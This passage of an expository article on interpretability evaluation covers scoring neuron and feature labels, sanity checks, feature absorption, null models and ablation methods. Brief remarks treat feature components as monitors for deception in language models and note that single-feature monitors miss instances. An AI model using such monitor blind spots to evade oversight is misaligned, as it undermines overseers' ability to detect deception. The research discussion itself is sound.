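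| F1 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| IoU | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Accuracy | 94% | 98% |

Accuracy rises as the concept becomes rarer, because almost every input is now a true negative. A component that never fired would be even more accurate, at 99%. The AUROC does not change, so it is useful for comparing components across datasets, but it does not measure how many alarms would be false. To use a "deception" component as a monitor, one has to estimate how often deception occurs in ordinary use and calculate the precision at that rate.

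### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A good score should also be highest for the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is shown six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only for the three pets. Precision is perfect for the label "pet", but also for "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall is perfect for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so it identifies the right label.

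Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks on the scores. Both start from a neuron and its best available label. The missing labels test deletes the mark from a random half of the inputs that have the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds marks to random inputs until there are twice as many marks, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, across neurons and probes from vision and language models. They also ran the tests on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly, and required a score to fall more than 90% of the time in every test.

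The table gives their results for real networks. (The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the concept as a prediction of the firing. The names here follow the definitions above.)

| Score | Fell when half the marks were missing | Fell when the marks were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
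| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

F1, IoU and correlation passed. So did cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the averages, and a version of the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 10 pictures of dogs among 10,000, and someone removes the "dog" label from five of them. Those five now count as false alarms, but they are a tiny share of the 9,995 unlabeled pictures, so the AUROC falls only from 1 to about 0.9997, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features are especially prone to this problem because their training encourages them to fire rarely.

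The way researchers choose inputs can make a good metric unreliable. To save effort, several studies of language models had computed correlation on samples that combined top-activating examples with random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew half of each sample from the top 0.2% of activations, correlation fell in only 60% of cases in the extra labels test. Correlation behaved much like precision because so many of the sampled inputs activated the neuron.

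Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and tested how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 and IoU at 0.81, and precision at 0.67. They recommend the scores that passed, but warn that adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change its cosine similarity considerably. Correlation is therefore the safest single score, though precision and recall are still worth reporting because they show which kind of error the component makes.

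### Rating more than the top examples

Many studies show raters only a component's top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits them. This estimates precision at a very high threshold. It gives no information about weaker activations or about occurrences of the concept that leave the component silent, and the top examples can themselves mislead. A correlation over the whole dataset would include all of these, but someone has to mark every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost at about $600 for a single neuron and label, with three raters per picture. (The 2026 version of the paper has the title *Beyond Top Activations*.)

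Rating a random sample of pictures takes less work than rating all of them, but it works badly for rare concepts because a small sample may not contain a single example. The researchers therefore used a model that matches pictures with text to guess which pictures contained the concept. They used these guesses to estimate which pictures would contribute most to the correlation, and gave raters more of those. To correct for this oversampling, they gave less weight to ratings of the kinds of pictures they had oversampled more. This method, called importance sampling, reached the same accuracy with about one thirtieth of the ratings.

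Raters also make mistakes, and when a concept is rare, most of their reports of it can be wrong. In a trial with five neurons, raters disagreed with the dataset's own labels about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 100 out of 10,000 pictures contain lizards, one rater would correctly report 87 of them but would also report lizards in about 1,287 other pictures. Taking a majority vote among several raters still leaves many false reports. If a picture has a 1% chance of containing a lizard and two out of three raters report one, Bayes' rule puts the probability at only about 6%. If all three report one, the probability is about 75%, but a majority vote would count both pictures as containing lizards. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

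### How far a score holds for new inputs

Even with perfect marks, a score from one dataset is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked when one can trust the best-scoring label. They noticed that labelling a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse, since it searches for a human concept that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches a human concept. The mathematics that bounds a trained model's error on new data can therefore also bound the error in a neuron's score.

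By faithfulness they mean that the chosen label has a high score over the whole population of inputs. Suppose the researcher draws *n* inputs at random from that population and compares |*C*| candidate labels. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every label's measured score is within

√( ln(2|*C*| / *δ*) / 2*n* )

of its true value. The number of candidates appears in the formula because the more labels one tries, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 inputs and *δ* = 5%, the margin is about 0.023. The label that looks best can then be worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount.

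For AUROC, we have to divide the margin by √(*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the share of inputs that contain the concept. The margin becomes 0.23 if 1% of inputs contain the concept. If only 0.1% do, it is 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing. For precision, *n* is the number of inputs on which the component fires. If it fires on 500 of the 10,000, the margin is about 0.10. A small margin is of little use if the score cannot identify the right label, and accuracy, which converged fastest in Yan and colleagues' simulations, is one of the scores that failed both sanity checks.

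One way to measure stability, meaning whether different datasets would lead to the same label, is to resample the dataset 100 times with replacement and find the best label each time. The researcher then builds a short list by adding the winning labels, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the list contains the right label, provided that the right label is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. The researcher usually can't check either condition. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same pictures.

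When they applied this to neurons in an image classifier, the answer depended on the labelling method. One method gave mostly concrete labels that changed little between runs, while the other gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A method can thus give a neuron the same label on nearly every run while another method gives that neuron a different label.

The guarantee also applies only to inputs like those in the dataset. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its films. If the markings and cloudy areas nearly always appear together, testing more films from the same source will not reveal which one the neuron responds to.

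### The Arabic-script feature

One of the most thorough early measurements of selectivity in a language model came before these checks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an October 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues examined a very small language model with a single layer. Its 512 neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, one of which appeared to respond to Arabic script.

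Marking the concept by hand in millions of tokens was out of the question, so they built a computational proxy, an automatic score that stands in for human judgement. Arabic script has its own blocks of characters in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's writing systems, and this makes it easy to estimate how likely a piece of text *s* is in Arabic script and in the training data as a whole. The proxy is the logarithm of the ratio:

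log( *P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*) ).

The proxy is positive if the text is more typical of Arabic script than of the data in general. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a token that occurs only in Arabic script is about 770 times as likely there as in the data overall, and its proxy is about 6.6 (the natural logarithm of 770).

Bricken and colleagues first tested what they called specificity, which is precision in the terms used here. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. A precision of 81% is high for a concept with a base rate of 0.13%, because it means that the feature fired on at most about three in 10,000 other tokens. The component in the worked example, which fires on 2% of other inputs, would have a precision of about 6% at this base rate.

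The feature's recall, which the paper calls sensitivity, was less complete. In a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different feature for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the model split an Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature fired only on the last one, and another feature fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the proxy was 0.74.

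Because the autoencoder learns only from activations, it could find patterns in the text that don't affect the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested the feature's effect on output. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and the effect was larger where the feature had been more active. When they fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a similar feature, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91.

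Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because its concept was easy to define. They note that most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no simple proxy. Even a good proxy can be wrong. Their proxy for DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, had a correlation of 0.8 with a DNA feature, but some of the disagreement arose because the proxy missed sequences with spaces or punctuation that the feature responded to. Since a score measures the agreement between a component and a set of marks, a low score may mean that the marks need correcting.

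### Features that miss instances of their concept

Gaps like those at "al-" are common. A feature that fires only on harmful requests may still not fire on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss relevant text in this way, without describing the features in words. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 pieces of text on which the feature fired and asked it to write 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

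Tian and colleagues applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most features did well, but among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts resembled the old ones, the team had people compare them without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

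Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and the same trend appeared across seven types of autoencoder. These averages may not represent all features, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders.

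Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had identified one cause in *A is for Absorption* (2024), the pressure to keep few features active at once. If the network's activations contain one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig", a picture of a pig would need two active features. The autoencoder can use only one if it learns a "pig" feature whose direction already includes the "mammal" part. The "mammal" feature can then stay off for pigs, so in effect it means "mammal except pig". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a general feature failing to fire on part of a more specific concept that it should include.

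The resulting gaps are hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the feature would not see the tokens it misses.

First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because the right answer is always known. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the *SAEBench* procedure, in which researchers train a probe to predict a token's first letter from the network's activations and use probes to find the main features for each letter. They then look for tokens whose first letter the probe predicts correctly but the main features miss. They count such a token as absorbed if another feature fires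 on it and points in nearly the same direction as the probe. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature covers seven of ten words that start with S and other features cover the remaining three, so the score is 30%.

The probe's success shows that the network's activations still carry the information that the token begins with S, so these misses come from how the autoencoder divided up the activations. This supports the claim that the network represents this information, but a monitor that watches a single feature would still miss these tokens.

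A monitor could use several related features together, but the extra features add false alarms. Suppose a second feature is added to the component in the worked example. It detects half of the concept inputs that the component missed, but also fires on another 1% of inputs without the concept. Recall rises from 90% to 95%, but if the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, precision falls from 31% to 24%.

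## When selective responses misled researchers about networks

### Top examples that changed with the dataset

Researchers often label a component by reading its top-activating examples, the inputs from a dataset on which it is most active. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that these examples can differ greatly between datasets. Neuron 221, one of 768 in BERT's final layer, was most active on questions about the meaning of a song when the dataset was questions from Quora. In sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples were events introduced by a date, and in a collection of novels they were sentences about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who read only the Quora examples would have called the neuron a detector of song titles.

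Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most in each of four datasets. They mixed in sets of ten random sentences, and two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. But each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. The researchers also ran the procedure on random directions in activation space, and both annotators found a pattern 82% of the time. There is no reason to expect a random direction to detect a concept, so a pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most is poor evidence that the neuron detects one.

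A random direction can have coherent top examples because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters in the 768-dimensional space. A sentence's activation for a direction measures how far it lies along that direction, and the ten farthest sentences often belong to one cluster at the edge. If that cluster contains questions about songs, the direction looks like a song detector, even if other questions about songs have low activations. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest along the direction differs between datasets.

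The evidence for separate regions is strong, since a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. The evidence for clusters is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The average overlap between the two sets of distances was small, at 2.6% when annotators had found a pattern and 1.0% when they hadn't.

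Testing the label on a second dataset would have exposed the mistake, but merging the datasets first might have hidden it. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset all exceeded its highest activation in the other, so the top ten examples from the merged pair would all have come from one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote one particular next word or word piece, addresses this problem by counting how many text collections a neuron's top examples come from. It reports that its sets of top examples came from at least two collections, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

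Looking at the whole range of activations also helps. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, so most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold across all four. Chance alone would produce almost none, however, so some neurons do follow something general.

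### Images made to excite a unit

Top examples also cannot separate properties that occur together, such as a dog's eyes and a dog's face. Feature visualisation seemed to offer a way around this. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a unit, so that the final image should show what excites the unit and little else. (In these studies a unit is often a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture.)

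If the images show what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how hiding part of a picture changes the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with units from Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph that strongly activated it. Each copy had a square covering a different part, one placed to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

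Participants chose correctly 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and 66–67% of the time with other reference images, such as the unit's top-activating photographs. A group that saw no reference images scored 60%. So 10 of the 18 points by which the synthetic-image group beat guessing required no information about the unit. The synthetic images helped a little, about as much as ordinary photographs, even though the researchers had chosen the positions of the squares to make the difference as large as possible.

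Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes a synthetic image the same way as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used the final layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class. They fed the synthetic image for a class such as "cat" back into the network and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore excite the "cat" unit without producing the intermediate activations that photographs of cats produce.

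Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. Even without tampering, a visualisation shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1 and share their most and least exciting images. The first stays near 0 except on images very close to the most exciting one, while the second stays near 1 except on images very close to the least exciting one. Their visualisations are identical, but their activations differ widely on almost every photograph.

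If activations are scaled from 0 to 1, someone who knows only the two extreme images and their activations can always guess 0.5 for a new picture and be wrong by at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. This result describes the worst case, and the small gain that Zimmermann and colleagues measured suggests that real units are often more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Confirmation has to come from natural inputs, including ones that excite the unit only moderately.

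### Accurate labels for an untrained network

A label can also fit a component well and still mislead people about what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed the models' ability to predict text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe each feature using examples of text on which the feature fired. To score a description, they marked tokens in new examples and had a language model use the description to judge whether the feature fired on the marked tokens.

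In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped almost to chance only in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that scores otherwise stay high because a word such as "river" starts from the same vector every time, even in a random network, so its activations can remain recognisable several layers later. A feature may then fire only on "river", which makes "fires on the word river" an accurate description. The high score is evidence that the description fits, whether or not training produced the feature.

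Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, whereas in the random models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. This suggests that the later features of trained models are more abstract, although a feature that fires on many unrelated tokens would also have a wide spread.

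Trained and random networks do not always get similar scores. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in the smaller models, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relayed the response of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought that the automatic labelling method partly explained them. Even if it does, researchers still need to compare trained networks with random ones, because others use similar methods to label features.

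Researchers could also check whether a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high description scores for a random version of another language model, GPT-2, but those features did not recur from one training run to the next. Features can also fail to recur when the network itself is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of its features between runs. Recurrence makes a feature more credible, but requiring it would exclude most of the features in that autoencoder.

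### The dead salmon and null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared related to the task. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

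Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, use the salmon as a model for checking interpretability methods. A method fails if it still returns an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. They distinguish two kinds of failure. Correcting for the number of tests is enough to fix the salmon's kind. In the harder kind, a result is far above chance but no better than what the same method finds in a random network, as with many of the descriptions that Heap and colleagues scored.

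To test for the harder case, the researcher first chooses a measure of success *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks whose *T* is at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If three out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold only if none of them does as well as the trained one, which makes *p* 1/21.

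Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. This is probably because a random network still passes on which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" are strong clues. Probes that predict a word's part of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers still carry that information, but much of it was already in the input word vectors.

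The answer therefore depends on what the null model keeps. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before any layer had processed them. When the researchers kept these trained vectors but made the later layers random, the share fell to about 38% at the last layer. Probes did significantly better on the trained layers than on the random ones towards the end of the network, so the trained layers added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

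The autoencoder can be the random part instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components keep their random starting values throughout training. If a score measures whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, the ordinary version should do much better. Each comparison addresses a different doubt:

| Null model | Doubt that a clear difference would address |
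|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method may be fitting noise |
| Random direction in the same activations | Any direction might look equally meaningful |
| Random layers after trained word vectors | The information might already be in the word vectors |
| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture might be enough to produce the result |
| Autoencoder with random, fixed components | The autoencoder might score as well without learning those components |

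Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour and inputs a claim covers, whether it is about a correlation or a cause, which alternative explanations they considered, and which of those they ruled out with null models. They also ask researchers to report the uncertainty that comes from the choice of data, random starting values and analysis, and to report all the explanations if several fit equally well. They answer the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them by pointing out that many of the fixes so far have been statistical checks, which researchers invented separately for each method. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

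### Testing labels on new inputs

The BERT example shows that researchers should test a label on inputs from a different source than the ones that suggested it. Even then, a dataset may contain few examples of the concept, or none without some other property that usually accompanies it. Image generators and language models can now produce the missing examples. To test the label "dog", a researcher could generate images of dogs in unusual places, along with images of wolves or furry slippers. If the label is right, the component should respond only to the dogs.

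Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built a method of this kind for image classifiers. It works in three stages:

1. Select: keep neurons whose activation on the top 1% of pictures is far above their median activation, and collect the 20 pictures that excite each neuron most.
2. Hypothesise: crop each picture to the part that excites the neuron, group similar crops, and use a model that matches pictures with text to choose two labels for each group.
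3. Verify: generate new pictures from each label and measure the activation rate, the share of them that excite the neuron more than 99% of the original dataset does.

One neuron received the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both based on pictures that strongly activated it. The activation rate was 26% for the first label and 98% for the second. Across neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the average rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. The new method discards labels with below-average rates and then recalculates the average. If three labels have rates of 90%, 80% and 40%, their average is 70%, and discarding the 40% label raises it to 85% without improving the other two. When Ji and colleagues left out this verification stage, the average was 72.9%, so nearly half of the lead came from discarding weak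 labels. Discarding them is useful, but testing the remaining labels on new pictures would give a fairer final score.

The activation rate is also a form of recall, so it can't show that a label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs but is labeled "poodle", only pictures of other breeds would reveal the mistake. The rate depends on the image generator too. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate fell to 75.5%, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views.

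Neuroscientists have begun to test descriptions of brain cells in a similar way. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques and 205 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. They used a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict each cell's response to a picture. The twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and a language model summarised descriptions of the 15 that should excite each cell most. The researchers instructed the language model to describe visible features, such as a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight, rather than name an object such as an eye. An image generator then produced new pictures from the summary, and a program shifted, rotated and resized them to find the version with the strongest predicted response.

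For 96.1% of the V4 cells, the best generated picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of the photographs. Random photographs that went through the same search reached that level for only 8.8% of the cells. This comparison is needed because trying many positions and sizes raises the response to almost any picture. Lad and colleagues also tested descriptions of what silences a cell, in cells with enough ongoing activity to show a decrease. In V4, the predicted response was lower than for 95% of the photographs in 97.6% of these cells, compared with 13.3% for random pictures. In V1 the figure was only 56.6%, perhaps because exact angles and fine stripes are hard to specify in words.

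The 96.1% comes from a lenient test, because one successful picture per cell was enough. The test also excluded the 48% of recorded V4 cells that the twin did not predict well. No monkey saw the generated pictures. Earlier experiments with live animals have supported similar twins, but Lad and colleagues still call direct recordings an essential next step. They also point out that the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from similar photographs and may share biases. The random photographs went through the same twin, so shared biases alone cannot explain the difference, but the descriptions might still fail for other kinds of images.

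Even a complete set of such tests, with live recordings and well-chosen counterexamples, would measure only what makes a component respond. Units A and B in the toy networks would get the same score, although no other part of the network uses B's output. To find out whether a network used a response, Ji and colleagues had to intervene. When they removed a neuron in ResNet-50 that responded mainly to cats' eyes, the network's accuracy fell mostly on cat categories.

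## Removing the component to test whether it is needed

Ablating a network component differs from lesioning a brain, which leaves nothing where the tissue was, because the network's later layers still take a number from the component as input. The experimenter has to choose that number, and the result can depend heavily on the choice.

### What to put in the component's place

The usual methods answer different questions:

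- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It tests what happens if the component adds nothing at all to the later layers' sums.
- Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. It tests what happens if the component contributes its usual amount but no longer varies with the input.
- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, chosen at random. It tests what happens if the component varies as much as ever, but the variation has nothing to do with the current input.

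Suppose a component's activation is 5 on inputs without a concept and 6 on inputs with it. The next layer subtracts 5, so the rest of the network receives 0 or 1. If the concept occurs in 10% of inputs, the average activation is 5.1. The table shows what the rest of the network receives after each kind of ablation and the average squared difference between this and the normal value over all inputs.

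| Ablation | What the rest of the network receives | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 on every input | 26.1 |
| Mean | 0.1 on every input | 0.09 |
| Resample | 0 on 90% of inputs and 1 on 10%, whether or not they contain the concept | 0.18 |

Zero ablation may break the output on every input, because −5 never occurs in normal use. The experimenter might then conclude that the network needs the component for everything, when it only indicates whether the concept is present. Mean ablation removes only that information. Resample ablation removes it too, but makes the component falsely indicate the concept on one in ten of the inputs without it.

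Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the harm done by the replacement value spoofing. Spoofing can make a network treat an input as a different one, or in a way that it never treated any input in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant *a* that does the least damage:

*a** = the *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*; *a*), *M*(*x*)),

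where *M*(*x*) is the normal output on input *x*, *M*(*x*; *a*) is the output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. Any value chosen without regard to the input deletes all the component's information about it, so whatever further damage another such method does must be spoofing. In the example, the best constant is the mean. In real networks it can be far from the mean, and Li and Janson searched for it by gradient descent. They tested the attention heads and layers of the language model GPT-2 small on a task described below. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zeroing. Most of what the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing.

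Mean ablation has another drawback when the concept is rare. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the concept and call the component's activation *a* on the input under test and *a*′ on its partner. With *m* as the midpoint between the two and Δ = *a*′ − *a*, replacing the activation with *v* gives a dose of

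*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 puts the activation halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the example, an input with the concept has *a* = 6, *a*′ = 5 and *m* = 5.5. Mean ablation gives a dose of −0.8, which is nearly a full switch to "concept absent", and zero ablation gives −11. Inputs without the concept barely change under mean ablation, so the experimenter has to measure the damage on inputs that contain the concept. An average over all inputs would make the component look unimportant. Because the results can differ so much between types of ablation, Mechanistic Validity treats the type as part of the claim, as in "necessary for this behaviour under zero ablation" or "under resampling".

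### A decision area that seemed unnecessary

Removing a component can also leave behaviour unchanged even though the component normally contributes to it. A dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey cortex shows how. Neurons there change their firing gradually as the monkey gathers evidence for a decision it will report with an eye movement. Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and saw no effect on the monkeys' decisions about visual motion. Another team found only a very small effect.

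Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that unaffected neurons had made up for the loss. They mapped the relevant neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex in one hemisphere as the earlier teams had. Two monkeys judged whether dots were drifting left or right, and the other two judged which of two targets, one on each side, had appeared first.

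In the first 100 trials after the injection, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially correct on only about 60% of trials when the correct answer was on that side, and on 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth, a different drug silenced the neurons by acting on an engineered receptor. An average over a long session could easily miss such an effect. For example, a bias that lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for 250 trials and then disappears lowers the average over 2,000 trials by only 2.5 points.

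Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so the drug had not worn off. Two of the monkeys also still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end, so they had recovered only on the task they had been practising. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which neurons compensated. Those neurons could be in spared parts of LIP, in LIP in the other hemisphere or in the frontal cortex. In an earlier experiment on area MT, compensation was even faster, happening within a single trial.

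This does not fully explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the tasks also differed in difficulty and in the display. Some moving elements in the earlier display were very easy to see, so the monkeys may not have needed to gather evidence over time. The effect of silencing LIP also depends on the kind of decision. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018), two monkeys chose freely between two equally rewarded targets. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 23–36% when the monkeys chose with their eyes, but by only 11–12% when they used a joystick. Their eye movements to a single target remained normal.

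A more direct way to test for compensation is to remove the suspected backup as well. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field (in the cortex) or the superior colliculus (in the midbrain) makes a monkey move its eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, permanently losing one of these areas impairs eye movements only temporarily, but losing both impairs them lastingly. An experimenter who removed only one area and tested the monkey after it had recovered would have judged that area unnecessary.

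### Self-repair in language models

The monkeys needed hundreds of trials to compensate, but a language model's later layers can make up for much of the loss from an ablation within the same run, even though the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which consists of ordinary neurons. Both add their outputs to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate a part's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the most likely token. If nothing else changed, removing the part would lower that logit by the same amount.

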